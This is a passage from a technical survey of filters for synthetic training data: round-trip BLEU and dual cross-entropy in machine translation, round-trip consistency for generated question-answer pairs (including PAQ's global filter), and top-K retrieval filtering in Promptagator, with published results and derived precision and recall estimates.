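Unlike MASS, XLM is also trained on denoising, which means restoring deliberately corrupted sentences. When Khatri and Bhattacharyya added denoising to the weighted version of MASS, the English-to-French score rose to 27.0, from 26.6 for the original system. They did not test MASS with denoising but without the weights, so the gain may come entirely from denoising, not the round trip.

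The weighted XLM system for English to French did worse than the unweighted one early in training but overtook it later. Khatri and Bhattacharyya attribute the early gap to the poor quality of the translations at that stage. The weights may have made the problem worse, since they concentrate training on sentences that translating back reproduces closely, including any that the model copied without translating.

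### Choosing which language to start from

Akella, Allu and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Pair-Wise NMT for Indian Languages*, built a round-trip filter for translation from English into eight Indian languages. They call it XX-EN-XX, where XX is the Indian language. For example, an existing multilingual model translates a Gujarati sentence into English and back. The filter keeps the original sentence and its English translation if the result has a high enough sentence-level BLEU score against the original. The final system then trains on machine-translated English sources and original Gujarati targets.

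They preferred this order to EN-XX-EN because the model translated better into English. Starting from English would have put the weaker direction first, and its errors would have carried over into the return translation. Fewer pairs would then have passed, unless they lowered the threshold and accepted worse ones.

Akella and colleagues set the threshold for each language slightly above its mean score. Higher thresholds filled the data with short sentences, which are easier to reproduce word for word. The share of pairs that passed ranged from 3.5% for Hindi (140,000 of 4 million) to about 39% for Tamil (34,000 of 88,000).

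| Language (test set) | Pairs before filtering | Pairs after filtering | BLEU of the multilingual model | BLEU of the final system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hindi | 4,000,000 | 140,000 | 16.93 | 16.67 |
| Punjabi | 58,000 | 7,000 | 21.36 | 23.52 |
| Marathi | 178,000 | 58,000 | 9.84 | 9.89 |
| Gujarati | 370,000 | 39,000 | 12.92 | 14.37 |
| Tamil (MKB) | 88,000 | 34,000 | 4.86 | 5.69 |
| Tamil (UFAL) | 88,000 | 34,000 | 7.80 | 19.07 |
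| Malayalam | 178,000 | 52,000 | 2.65 | 6.40 |
| Urdu | 400,000 | 105,000 | 22.16 | 24.76 |
| Odia | 221,000 | 64,000 | 0.96 | 10.84 |

These gains are weak evidence for the filter because Akella and colleagues did not train a system on the unfiltered pairs. They also fine-tuned the model on human-translated pairs both before and after the synthetic data. The Tamil results suggest that this fine-tuning may have contributed substantially, since the gain was 11.3 points on the UFAL test, which comes from the same collection as 167,000 of the human pairs, but only 0.8 on the other test. The paper's text also reports a gain of 10.49 points for Urdu, but the scores in its results table differ by only 2.60.

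### Scoring both directions without translating

A translation model can also score an existing translation by calculating its probability. Junczys-Dowmunt (2018) used these scores in *Dual Conditional Cross-Entropy Filtering of Noisy Parallel Corpora* to check a pair in both directions without generating any text.

Let x and y be the two halves of a pair. Model A translates from the language of x to that of y, and model B translates the other way. The word-normalised cross-entropy of y given x is

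H_A(y | x) = −(1/|y|) × log P_A(y | x),

where P_A is model A's probability and |y| is the number of words in y. This is the training loss from the previous section, averaged per word. H_B(x | y) is the same quantity for the opposite direction. The score of the pair is

|H_A(y | x) − H_B(x | y)| + ½ (H_A(y | x) + H_B(x | y)),

and lower is better. To get a quality value between 0 and 1, Junczys-Dowmunt takes exp(−score).

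The first term penalises disagreement between the two models, on the assumption that a real translation should be about equally probable in both directions. The second term, the average, is high for pairs to which both models assign low probability. In the invented example below, a is model A's average probability per word (the geometric mean), and b is model B's.

| Pair | a | b | H_A | H_B | Disagreement | Average | Score | Quality |
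| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likely in both directions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Unlikely in both directions | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| Likely in one direction only | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 3.00 | 2.30 | 1.84 | 4.15 | 0.016 |

The quality value simplifies to √(ab) × min(a, b) / max(a, b). The third pair therefore scores lower than the second, although model A gives it ten times the probability per word. "Yes" as a translation of "I can sing" could have probabilities like the third pair's. A weak generator may give a short, common word a high probability, but a model translating "yes" is unlikely to give a high probability to a sentence about singing.

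This method can keep good pairs that a decoded round trip rejects, such as "Why were you late?", which failed because the checker produced a different wording. If the checker still assigns the original wording a fairly high probability, the cross-entropy stays low and the pair can pass.

It can also catch some errors that a decoded round trip misses. Suppose a generated source contains an extra phrase, like the "Mr President" that sampling added in an earlier example. The checker might leave the phrase out and return the original perfectly, but model A would still give the extra words a low probability because nothing in x corresponds to them. This works less well if model A itself generated the sentence by beam search, because it will then tend to give its own output a high probability.

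Junczys-Dowmunt tested the method on web pages rather than synthetic text. The 2018 WMT filtering contest supplied German–English pairs containing a billion English words, from which entrants had to select the best 100 million words. Many of the pairs were in the wrong language or were not translations. He trained the two scoring models on a million clean pairs, used them to select the data, and trained a German-to-English system on the selection alone.

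| Selection method | BLEU, 2016 test | BLEU, 2017 test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 16.2 | 14.1 |
| Language check, then random | 26.6 | 23.3 |
| Language check and dual cross-entropy | 35.1 | 30.2 |
| The same without the disagreement term | 33.8 | 29.3 |
| The same without the average term | 31.7 | 27.4 |
| Language check, dual cross-entropy and a preference for news-like English | 36.0 | 31.0 |

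A system trained on the contest's clean data scored 33.9 and 29.0, so the filtered web text was the better training set. The full method came first in three of the contest's four categories and third in the other, out of 48 entries. The method needs the language check. Without it, the score fell to 15.4, below random selection, because untranslated copies get high probabilities in both directions.

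Misaligned web pages are probably easier to spot than a translation model's errors, so these gains may not carry over to synthetic pairs.

### Filters that make no round trip

A round trip requires a second translation model and a second pass over the data. Several filters avoid this and need less compute, and some studies compare them on the same sentences.

The filter that takes the least compute uses a language model to score only the synthetic source. Imankulova and colleagues tried it at ten thresholds on their Russian–Japanese data. The best test score was 18.0, below the 18.7 from human pairs alone, whereas the round-trip filter beat that baseline at eight of its ten thresholds. The language model doesn't compare the source with its target, so it can give a wrong translation a high score, as it did with "yes" in the "I can sing" example.

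Rikters and Fishel (2017), in *Confidence through Attention*, compared filtering by a language model with filtering by the generator's own attention weights, which link each output word to words of the input. Scattered weights, or input words that receive far too little or too much attention, suggest a bad translation. Rikters and Fishel used each method to select the better half of about 6 million back-translated sentences. The attention filter gave the better system in three of four directions, and the language model gave the better one for English to Latvian. Neither method matched human judgement well. On 200 sentences per direction, the overlap was 56% to 58% for the language model and 52% to 60% for attention. One reason is that the attention score, like BLEU, penalises good translations that are not word for word.

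Cross-lingual similarity is the most direct challenge to round-trip BLEU. *Improving Neural Machine Translation by Filtering Synthetic Parallel Data* (Xu, Ko and Seo, 2019) represents each sentence by the average of its word embeddings. A mapping learned from a 4,000-word dictionary places Korean and English embeddings in the same space, so the filter can compare the Korean source directly with the English target. Xu, Ko and Seo had 207,000 human pairs and added ten synthetic pairs for each. The table gives BLEU on the 2016 and 2017 tests.

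| Threshold | Round-trip BLEU filter | Cross-lingual similarity filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 18.01 / 15.48 | 18.01 / 15.48 |
| 0.1 | 17.97 / 15.66 | 18.03 / 15.73 |
| 0.2 | 17.67 / 15.26 | 18.11 / 15.70 |
| 0.3 | 17.45 / 15.39 | 18.73 / 16.10 |
| 0.4 | 16.93 / 14.65 | 18.20 / 15.97 |

Filtering by round-trip BLEU gave no clear gain and did more harm as the threshold rose. Filtering by similarity helped a little at every threshold. The best gain, 0.7 points, is probably somewhat too high because it is the best of four settings compared on the test sets.

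The same threshold can keep different amounts of data under the two filters, so Xu and colleagues also compared equal amounts. They trained separately on each filter's 200,000 highest-ranked pairs, without human pairs. The 2016 score was 5.7 with round-trip BLEU and 8.3 with similarity. With 400,000 pairs each, the scores were closer, at 8.4 and 10.1. Akella and colleagues observed that the top of a round-trip ranking contains many short, simple sentences, which is a likely reason for the gap.

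Surprisingly, this crude measure performed best. The mapping found the right translation for only 43% of test words, and averaging word embeddings ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average.

Similarity was not the better filter in every experiment. When Junczys-Dowmunt replaced dual cross-entropy with a similarity score taken from a translation model, BLEU fell from 35.1 to 34.5 on the 2016 test. Adding similarity to his best method also lowered the score slightly. The weakness in Xu's experiment may therefore come from using BLEU and a single decoded sentence rather than from checking both directions. Testing this would require comparing all three methods on the same synthetic pairs.

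Similarity filters can also be trained to detect small differences in meaning. In *Can Synthetic Translations Improve Bitext Quality?*, Briakou and Carpuat (2022) trained a classifier on sentence pairs they had damaged by deleting or replacing words and phrases. They applied it to pairs collected from Wikipedia by automatic search, many of which were not exact translations. In one pair, a man dies in Athens in the Greek sentence but in London in the English one. They used a translation model to produce a new version of each half, and replaced the original only if the classifier rated the new version better by a clear margin.

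Three bilingual speakers judged a sample of 100 English–Greek candidates. They preferred the machine translation to the original in 60% of all cases, and in 87.5% of the cases that the classifier selected. If "good" means better than the original, these figures are the base rate and the precision. The odds of a good pair rise from 1.5 to 7, so r/s, the ratio of the pass rates for good and bad pairs, is about 4.7. The margin was essential, because the speakers agreed with the classifier just 51% of the time when it preferred a candidate by only a small margin.

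### Translations written by language models

Developers now often have a large language model write the translations, and the filters in recent papers take other forms:

- *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs* (2025) applies a language identifier to translations by GPT-4o and removes about 0.45% of the sentences.
- *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) has a separate 70-billion-parameter model grade each translation, and keeps only those with full marks on every criterion. A second check tests whether a translated prompt and its translated response still fit together.
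- *Enhancing Document-Level Machine Translation via Filtered Synthetic Corpora and Two-Stage LLM Adaptation* (2026) combines BLEU, COMET (a trained quality score) and cross-lingual embedding similarity to remove invented or missing content.
- *CAT-Translate* (2026) compares the lengths of the Japanese and English texts, which catches omissions and explanations that the model added to its translation. It also removes texts with too much formatting or with leftover markers from the model's reasoning.

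None of these filters relies on translating the text back. No one appears to have measured the gains from round-trip BLEU again with current language models, although a repeat may exist outside these papers. The published figures come from small translation models of 2017 to 2020 and may no longer hold.

The old results give some reason to expect the filter to help less today, at least for widely used languages. It helped most when the generator was very poor and did harm when the generator was good. Stronger generators produce a larger share of good pairs, so the filter has fewer bad pairs to remove and more good ones to discard by mistake. Filtering could still help with languages that current models write badly, such as Odia, but even there the Korean experiment suggests comparing meanings instead of words.

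## Question-answer pairs kept when a second model finds the same answer

Round-trip BLEU can give a good translation a low score because a sentence can come back in many correct wordings. This is much less of a problem in extractive question answering, where each answer is a short stretch of text from a passage, such as a date or a name. One model generates a question for a given answer, and a second model tries to answer it from the passage. The pair is kept if the second model finds the same stretch of text.

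Alberti and colleagues at Google built such a filter in 2019 and used it to make millions of training examples. They also read a small sample of the pairs the filter discarded, so we can estimate how many good pairs it lost.

### From a passage to a training example

An extractor picks an answer from the passage, such as "1903" in the World Series example. The generator writes a question for that answer, and the checker answers the question without seeing the original answer. If the two answers match, the filter keeps the passage, question and answer as one training example.

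All three models are versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and learned their tasks from human-written questions. The extractor chooses at random among its ten most probable answers, so the examples cover more than the most obvious facts. The checker always returns its best answer.

A model chooses the answer from a passage written by a person, so an example can contain an error before the question is generated, for instance if the model extracts only half of a name.

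Alberti and colleagues ran the procedure twice on 8 million Wikipedia passages, each up to 512 words or word pieces long. One run used models trained on SQuAD2, whose questions annotators wrote while looking at a passage, and the other used models trained on Natural Questions, which contains real Google searches. The two sets of models generated different kinds of question. From the same passage, the SQuAD2 models generated a question about the weight of a hotel, and the Natural Questions models generated one about the population of Chicago in 1857.

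The filter kept 2.4 million examples (30%) from the SQuAD2 models and 3.2 million (40%) from the Natural Questions models. Alberti and colleagues then added unanswerable questions by pairing generated questions with a different part of the same Wikipedia page, which brought the totals to 3 million and 4 million.

### Results with and without the filter

The question-answering models were trained first on the synthetic examples and then on human-written questions. The table shows scores on the SQuAD2 development set. Exact match is the percentage of questions the model answers exactly as the annotator did, and F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words.

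| Training data | Exact match | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-Large, human questions only | 78.7 | 81.9 |
| BERT-Large, plus 3 million SQuAD2-style examples | 80.1 | 82.8 |
| BERT-Large, plus both synthetic sets | 81.2 | 84.0 |
| Improved BERT, human questions only | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| Improved BERT, plus 50 million SQuAD2-style examples | 85.1 | 87.9 |

The last row also used a stronger generator, first trained to predict the next sentence in a large body of text. Six such models combined reached 86.7 exact match on the test set, just below the human score of 86.8.

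On Natural Questions, 4 million synthetic examples raised F1 for short answers from 52.7 to 55.1 on the development set, which closed about half the gap between the model and a single human annotator. On the test set, F1 rose less, from 52.1 to 53.9. This gain came entirely from answering more questions, as recall rose from 44.0 to 47.7 while precision fell from 63.8 to 62.1.

These figures reflect the synthetic data as a whole. To isolate the filter's effect, Alberti and colleagues plotted SQuAD2 accuracy against the amount of synthetic data, with and without the round-trip check. Accuracy rose with more data in both cases and was higher with the check. Mixing the two question styles also worked better than using the same amount of SQuAD2-style data alone.

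### What the hand inspection implies

Of 46 examples that had passed the filter, 39% were correct, compared with 16% of 44 that it had discarded. So most of the data that improved the models was wrong.

These two percentages and the pass rates are enough to estimate the base rate and the recall. The calculation below treats both groups as random samples. Alberti and colleagues do not say which of the two synthetic sets they inspected, so the calculation uses each pass rate in turn. They did not report these estimates, which are derived from their published figures.

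| Quantity | If 30% of pairs passed | If 40% of pairs passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good pairs kept, as a share of all pairs | 0.30 × 0.39 = 11.7% | 0.40 × 0.39 = 15.6% |
| Good pairs discarded, as a share of all pairs | 0.70 × 0.16 = 11.2% | 0.60 × 0.16 = 9.6% |
| Base rate | 22.9% | 25.2% |
| Recall (r) | 51% | 62% |
| Share of bad pairs that passed (s) | 24% | 33% |
| r/s | 2.2 | 1.9 |

On these estimates, about a quarter of the pairs were good before filtering, and the filter kept between half and three fifths of the good ones. With a 30% pass rate, the 8 million passages produced about 1.8 million good pairs, and the filter threw away nearly half of those. The ratio r/s of about 2 means that filtering roughly doubled the odds that a pair was good, which is a modest improvement for a check that requires running another model over every pair.

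The sample is very small, with 18 correct examples in the kept group and 7 in the discarded one. The 95% confidence interval for the share of correct examples is 26% to 54% in the kept group and 8% to 29% in the discarded group. The difference between the groups is probably real, but it could be from about 5 to 41 percentage points. If three of the correct kept examples had been judged wrong, and three of the wrong discarded examples had been judged correct, r/s would fall to about 1.4 and recall to between 38% and 49%.

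Much also depends on what the readers counted as correct, which the paper does not define. A strict reader might reject an answer with one extra word, even though the example could still be useful for training.

### How mostly wrong data can help

One of the generated examples asks when the television series *Rick and Morty* came out and gives the answer as 2012, but the series began in December 2013. The wrong example still gives a model practice in answering a "when" question with a year from the passage. Later training on human-written questions can correct some of the bad habits that such examples cause.

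The speculative explanation that Alberti and colleagues sketched comes from the theory of semi-supervised learning, which studies how unlabelled data can reduce the need for labelled data. Training chooses a setting θ of the model's parameters. With labelled data alone, it looks for the setting that maximises

L(θ) = sum of log p(a | q, c; θ) over the human-written examples,

where p is the probability that the model assigns to answer a, given question q and passage c. When there are few labelled examples, many settings fit them well, including some that would do badly on new questions.

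The synthetic examples can rule out some of those settings. Let β(θ) be the average of log p(a | q, c; θ) over the synthetic examples. Training maximises L(θ) only among settings where β(θ) is at least some value γ. This helps if the requirement removes a large share of all possible settings but leaves the good ones. Training then needs fewer labelled examples to find a good setting among those that remain.

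In practice, people train on the synthetic examples first, which raises β, and then on the human-written ones, which raises L, rather than solving this constrained problem directly. This may leave both β and L fairly high.

The argument requires only that good models fit the synthetic examples better than bad models do, even if most of the examples are wrong. Suppose each passage has 50 possible answers and 39 of 100 synthetic examples are correct, with the errors scattered at random. A model that always answers correctly will match 39 of the examples and one that guesses will match about two, so the data still clearly separates them.

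This helps explain why 39% precision can be enough here, although the theorem by Feng and colleagues puts the threshold at 50%. Their theorem covers two classes, so every error gives the same wrong label. With many possible answers, the correct one can be the most common without having a majority.

However, errors that survive a round trip are unlikely to be random. The checker predicted each one from the question and passage, so another model can probably learn to predict them too. A filtered set with 39% precision may therefore be less useful than a set with the same precision and random errors. The argument also supports synthetic data in general more than it supports filtering, since it requires only that a significant proportion of the examples be correct.

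### Writing two questions for each answer

If the filter loses nearly half of the good pairs, one remedy is to generate two questions for each answer. A team at Nvidia tested this in *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data*, using different sampling settings for the two questions and filtering each one separately. An answer stays in the data if either question passes, and it provides two examples if both pass.

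The team split the training set of SQuAD1.1 in half. SQuAD1.1 is an earlier version of SQuAD2 in which every question has an answer. They trained the generators and the checker on one half and generated new questions for the passages in the other. In some experiments they kept the annotators' answers, and in others a model chose the answers. The table gives exact match after training on the resulting data alone, averaged over five random splits. BERT-345M is Nvidia's version of BERT, with 345 million parameters and better pretraining than BERT-Large.

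| Source of answers | Filter | Questions | BERT-345M | BERT-Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators | None | 42,472 | 83.4 | 79.0 |
| Annotators | Round trip | 24,310 | 84.0 | 76.5 |
| Annotators | Two questions, round trip | 47,772 | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Model | None | 229,297 | 79.1 | 78.2 |
| Model | Round trip | 93,866 | 86.3 | 84.1 |
| Model | Two questions, round trip | 184,992 | 87.1 | 85.2 |
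| Human questions and answers | None | 42,472 | 86.3 | 82.4 |

The filter helped far more when a model chose the answers than when annotators did. It raised BERT-345M's score by 7.2 points with model-chosen answers, but by only 0.6 with the annotators' answers. BERT-Large lost 2.5 points with the annotators' answers, because the filter removed 43% of the data and this model needed more examples. The difference between the two kinds of answers fits the base-rate argument, because when annotators choose the answers, only the question can be bad, and the filter has fewer errors to remove. Much of the filter's benefit in this experiment therefore came from catching bad answers.

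Writing two questions per answer before filtering improved every result by 0.8 to 5.2 points compared with writing one. But it also doubled the amount of data, since the pass rate hardly changed. The team did not train on two unfiltered questions per answer, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from recovering lost answers rather than from having more examples.

Using a larger question generator improved exact match more than applying the basic filter did. With the annotators' answers and no filter, increasing the generator from 1.2 billion to 8.3 billion parameters raised exact match from 83.4 to 84.9. Filtering the smaller model's questions raised it from 83.4 to 84.0.

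The size of the checker also affected the score. With model-chosen answers and two questions per answer, a checker with 345 million parameters kept 144,322 questions and led to a score of 85.9, while one with 1.2 billion parameters kept 184,992 and led to 87.1. The team attributes this to the larger model answering more questions correctly and so letting more good examples through.

The largest experiment used 19.9 million synthetic questions about Wikipedia passages. BERT-345M scored 88.4 after training on these alone, compared with 87.7 after training on the 87,599 human-written questions in SQuAD1.1. Training on both sets raised the score to 89.4.

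In a more recent test, a small filtered set also worked better than a large unfiltered one. *RPDR* (2026) focuses on rarely mentioned facts and uses a round-trip filter to select training data for a retriever, a model that searches for passages that answer a question. The filter cut 86,000 synthetic examples to 22,000. Training on all 86,000 gave worse retrieval for both common and rare subjects on PopQA, a benchmark with many questions about obscure subjects. Running the procedure again recovered fewer than 1,000 of the rejected examples.

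### Replacing the checker with the generator's own confidence

*End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems* avoids the cost of a checker by using a number that the generator has already calculated. In this system, from a team at Amazon, one model reads a passage and writes a question, then reads both and writes the answer. The score of a pair is

sum of log p(aᵢ | c, q) over the words or word pieces aᵢ of the answer,

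where each probability also takes the earlier parts of the answer into account. For each passage, the team generated ten pairs and kept the five with the highest scores.

The answer consists of the model's most probable choice at each step, so the score measures how confident the model was. A two-part answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 scores −0.33, while a four-part answer with a probability of 0.9 for each part scores −0.42. The sum therefore favours short answers. The team also tried the average, which does not have this effect, but the sum worked slightly better.

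They trained the generator on SQuAD1.1 and used it to write questions about 100,000 passages each from Wikipedia pages, news articles, medical abstracts and film plots. The table shows exact match and F1 on a benchmark for each type of text. A smaller version of BERT, trained only on the data in the left-hand column, answered the questions.

| Training data | Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | NewsQA (news) | BioASQ (medicine) | DuoRC (film plots) |
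| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD1.1 | 44.7 / 58.9 | 39.5 / 56.4 | 44.4 / 56.1 | 28.9 / 34.9 |
| Synthetic, no filter | 47.1 / 62.6 | – | 46.9 / 58.9 | – |
| Synthetic, generator's confidence | 52.6 / 65.6 | 44.0 / 60.0 | 46.7 / 57.8 | 29.9 / 35.8 |
| Synthetic, round trip | 53.1 / 66.5 | 45.0 / 60.8 | 45.0 / 57.0 | 29.5 / 35.3 |

On Natural Questions, both filters helped. The round trip raised exact match by 6.0 points and F1 by 3.8 over no filter. The larger gain in exact match suggests that part of the benefit comes from removing answers with a few words too many or too few. Filtering by the generator's confidence gave almost the same result without a second model. With RoBERTa-large, a larger question-answering model that also trained on SQuAD1.1, exact match was 50.7 with no filter, 55.7 with the confidence filter and 56.4 with the round trip.

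On BioASQ, the round trip lowered exact match by 1.9 points compared with no filter. The benchmark has only 1,504 questions, so this could be chance. It could also be a weakness of the checker, since a model trained on Wikipedia questions will probably fail to answer some good medical ones. The confidence filter did not help much on BioASQ either. The paper's tables are inconsistent about which of two results belongs to this filter, but both have a lower F1 than no filter.

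Another limitation is the noisy confidence score. The team sorted the pairs by score, divided them into groups of 200 and checked how well a separate model's answers matched those in the pairs. Average agreement within groups rose with the score, but agreement on individual pairs varied widely. A threshold strict enough to keep only perfect matches would have discarded the vast majority of the data.

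*ScIRGen* (2025) applies a related idea to questions about scientific documents. Its filter compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer with and without the document. If the document makes the answer much more probable, the answer is likely to come from the document. On 100 human-rated examples, the filter raised the share of good answers by almost 10 points to 95%. The odds of a good answer roughly tripled, from a much higher starting point than in the 2019 experiment.

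This comparison cannot detect a bad question when the model can find the answer from the document alone. Detecting one would require removing the question instead, as Allamanis and colleagues did in their control.

A filter can also use a separate model's confidence without comparing answers. In *End-to-End QA on COVID-19*, Gangi Reddy, Iyer and colleagues (2020) call their method a round-trip consistency filter, but it checks only whether the question seems to have an answer in the passage. A separate model scores how much better each possible answer is than "no answer". The filter keeps the example if the highest score is at least 7.0, even if the best answer differs from the one in the example. This kept 380,000 of about 7.9 million examples, or 5%.

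Adding the examples that passed the filter raised exact match on 203 development questions from 35.5 to 38.6. Gangi Reddy and colleagues did not test the unfiltered examples, so it is unclear how much the filter contributed to this gain.

### Making the checker find the passage

All the filters above let the checker read the passage that the question came from, so they can keep questions that make sense only with that passage. For example, "Who won the match?" has a clear answer only when the reader has a report of one particular match. A checker that reads the report will answer correctly, so the pair passes, even if the finished system has to answer questions without knowing which passage they refer to.

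*PAQ* (Lewis, Wu and colleagues, 2021) therefore gives its checker only the question. The checker searches Wikipedia, reads the 50 passages it finds and works out the answer from them. The paper calls this global filtering and the usual method local filtering. In the notation of the first section, the reconstruction changes from g(f(x, c), c) to g(f(x, c), C), where c is the original passage and C is all of Wikipedia.

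RePAQ also uses the pairs differently, storing them and answering a user's question with the answer to the most similar stored question. Before it answers, a second model can reorder the 50 best matches. Wrong pairs do more harm in such a system because it can return their answers directly to users. The table compares the filters on one set of generated questions and reports exact match on the Natural Questions development set.

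| Stored pairs | Number of pairs | Search only | Search and reordering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-written | 87,900 | 27.9 | 31.8 |
| Generated, no filter | 58.0 million | 21.6 | 30.6 |
| Generated, local filter | 31.7 million | 28.3 | 34.9 |
| Generated, global filter | 14.1 million | 38.6 | 44.3 |

Without a filter, 58 million generated pairs gave worse results than 87,900 human-written ones. The local filter removed 45% of the generated pairs and added 4.3 points after reordering. The global filter removed 76% and added 13.7 points. This improvement cannot come from more data, because the best set of generated pairs was also the smallest.

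When Lewis and colleagues also increased the number of questions per answer from one to four, the score rose from 44.3 to 45.2 and the pass rate stayed at about 24%. They never saw accuracy fall when they added more pairs that had passed the global filter. The complete collection has 64.9 million pairs, selected from 279.2 million questions.

They read 50 questions from the collection and judged that 82% accurately reflected the passage and gave enough detail to find the answer. This is much higher than the 39% in the 2019 inspection, but the questions came from different generators and were probably judged by different standards. They did not judge any discarded questions, so the 82% does not show how much the filter improved the data.

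Some errors passed even this stricter test, in which the checker had to find its own evidence and reach the same answer as the original pair. One question was which country the village of Pinewood is in, with the answer "England", although there is also a Pinewood in the United States. Another was how many jerseys the basketball player Mitch Richmond has, with the answer "2", which was his shirt number. A third pair mixed up two historical figures called Ahmad Shah.

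The global filter probably also discards many good pairs. The checker answered only 46.1% of the human-written questions in the Natural Questions test correctly. If it did equally badly on the generated questions, the filter would discard more than half of the good pairs, though generated questions may be easier.

RePAQ still scored 47.7% on that test, slightly better than its own checker. Lewis and colleagues suggest that generated questions can be less ambiguous than human ones. The checker may fail on a user's vague question but correctly answer a clearer generated version, which RePAQ stores and can later retrieve. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, RePAQ scored 52.1% and the checker 53.1%. Lewis and colleagues think a stronger checker would improve RePAQ's score on TriviaQA.

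### Letting one model check itself

With large language models, developers no longer need to train a separate checker. In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, GPT-4 was given one or two examples and wrote new passages, each with a question and answer. It then answered the questions a second time, and the filter kept the pairs whose two answers matched. This is a weaker test than the earlier ones because GPT-4 wrote the passage as well as the question and answer, with no part written by a person.

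The experiments used small datasets about COVID-19 (CovidQA), privacy policies (PolicyQA) and technical support (TechQA). For the first two, the table shows exact match and F1 for RoBERTa-base, a small question-answering model. Trained only on the original human-written data, it scored 25.8 exact match and 50.9 F1 on CovidQA, and 30.6 exact match and 58.2 F1 on PolicyQA.

| Dataset and prompt | Synthetic data, no filter | Synthetic data, round trip |
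| --- | --- | --- |
| CovidQA, one example | 30.8 / 57.9 | 31.9 / 58.7 |
| CovidQA, two examples | 31.2 / 55.6 | 30.8 / 53.4 |
| PolicyQA, one example | 32.2 / 59.6 | 30.8 / 58.7 |
| PolicyQA, two examples | 31.0 / 59.1 | 30.5 / 58.5 |

The unfiltered synthetic data helped in every case, but filtering improved only one of the four results. The paper attributes the losses on PolicyQA to reduced variety and to the size of the original dataset, which has about 12,000 examples. GPT-4's questions may also have been good enough that the filter had little to remove. Since the same model wrote and checked each pair, it may have repeated its mistakes when checking. The TechQA results are inconclusive because the test set had only nine questions, so each one changed exact match by 11 points.

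Asking the model several times can reduce the effect of chance. *MatVerse* (2026), which presents a foundation model for materials science, filtered its synthetic training problems by collecting ten independent solutions to each and keeping only the problems where at least six agreed on the answer. Of 5,938 problems, 2,240 (38%) passed. This method compares the solutions with each other rather than with an existing answer, but a round-trip filter could use repeated attempts in the same way.

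Suppose the checker returns the given answer 70% of the time for a good pair and 30% of the time for a bad one. With a single attempt, r/s is 2.3. If at least six of ten independent attempts have to match, 85% of the good pairs and 5% of the bad ones pass, and r/s rises to about 18. But if the checker shares the generator's mistake and repeats it 90% of the time, the bad pair passes more than 99% of the time under the same rule.

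## Search queries kept when they retrieve their source document

The checker in PAQ's global filter searched all of Wikipedia for evidence, but the filter still compared two answers. Training data for a search model has no answers to compare, only queries paired with documents that satisfy them. The obvious round trip is to run each query through a search and check whether it retrieves its paired document.

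### From eight examples to a search model

*Promptagator* addresses collections that have plenty of documents but almost no recorded searches. A general search model often does badly on these because collections differ in what counts as a match. For most web searches the right document answers a question. In ArguAna, one of the test collections, the query is an argument and the right document is a counter-argument. A handful of examples can convey this, and the method has four steps:

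1. Show a large language model up to eight example pairs from the collection, then a new document, and have it write queries for that document. Repeat this for many documents.
2. Train a first retriever on all the resulting pairs.
3. Run each generated query through this retriever, and keep the query only if its source document is among the top K results.
4. Continue training the retriever on the pairs that remain.

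The document is given, the query is generated from it, and the first retriever checks the query. *Promptagator* sets K to 1, so a query is kept only if its source document ranks first.

The retriever turns queries and documents into vectors and computes a score s(q, d) for how well query q fits document d. It trains on batches of pairs, and for each pair it minimises

−log [ exp s(q, d) / sum of exp s(q, d′) over all documents d′ in the batch ].

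This raises the score of the source document and lowers the scores of the other documents in the batch, which the loss treats as wrong answers.

Developers could filter by a minimum similarity score instead of the document's rank. *Nomic Embed* (2024), which describes an open embedding model, tried such a threshold on text pairs collected from public sources. Manual inspection showed that the threshold discarded good pairs, and models trained on the remaining pairs retrieved less well than those trained on pairs filtered with a top-K rule. A short query may have low similarity to every document in the collection and still be closest to the right one.

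### Why a checker trained on noise can help

Alberti and colleagues trained their question-answering checkers on human-written questions, but *Promptagator* trains its checker on the same unfiltered pairs it then filters. This checker might therefore accept every pair it was trained on, depending on how the errors in those pairs are distributed.

Suppose the language model mistakenly pairs one page about lithium batteries with the query "how do bees make honey?". The training data also contains 199 similar queries about honey, all paired with pages about bees. If the retriever treats the 200 queries alike, it minimises its loss by giving the bee pages 99.5% of the probability and the battery page 0.5%. A search with the bad query then returns a bee page first, and the filter discards the pair. Other isolated errors mismatch queries and pages in different ways, so they don't form a pattern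 that the retriever could learn.

Suppose the language model writes the query "who founded [company]?" for a thousand company contact pages, filling in the right name each time, although none of the pages mentions a founder. A retriever trained on these pairs learns to match the company name and ignore the rest of the query. It then retrieves the source page for nearly every query, so those bad pairs pass the filter. The final retriever learns the same mistake from the filtered pairs.

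The filter would catch repeated queries that left out the name. If all thousand pages received the query "what is this page about?", the retriever could do no better than give each page a probability of one in a thousand. Only one page can come first, so at K = 1 the filter would discard at least 999 of the pairs. The dangerous errors follow a pattern but still contain enough detail to identify the document.

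The argument about isolated errors also assumes that the retriever has not memorised them. A large model trained for long enough can learn to match a particular honey query to a particular battery page. *Differential-informed Sample Selection Accelerates Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) observed this in a model that matches images to captions. Correct pairs had higher similarity on average than wrong ones in the first pass through the data, but the two groups increasingly overlapped as training continued. *INN* (2021) reports the same problem for classifiers, whose scores on their own training examples become less useful for identifying wrong labels. Scores on slightly altered inputs stayed informative for longer.

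This suggests filtering early, before the checker has seen each pair many times. Developers could also test a reworded version of each query, or train a checker on each half of the pairs and use it to filter the other half. Source2Synth, a later method for generating question-answer data, similarly trains its checker on one part of the unfiltered data and uses it to filter another. None of these precautions would catch the contact pages, since the pattern appears in both halves and remains after rewording.

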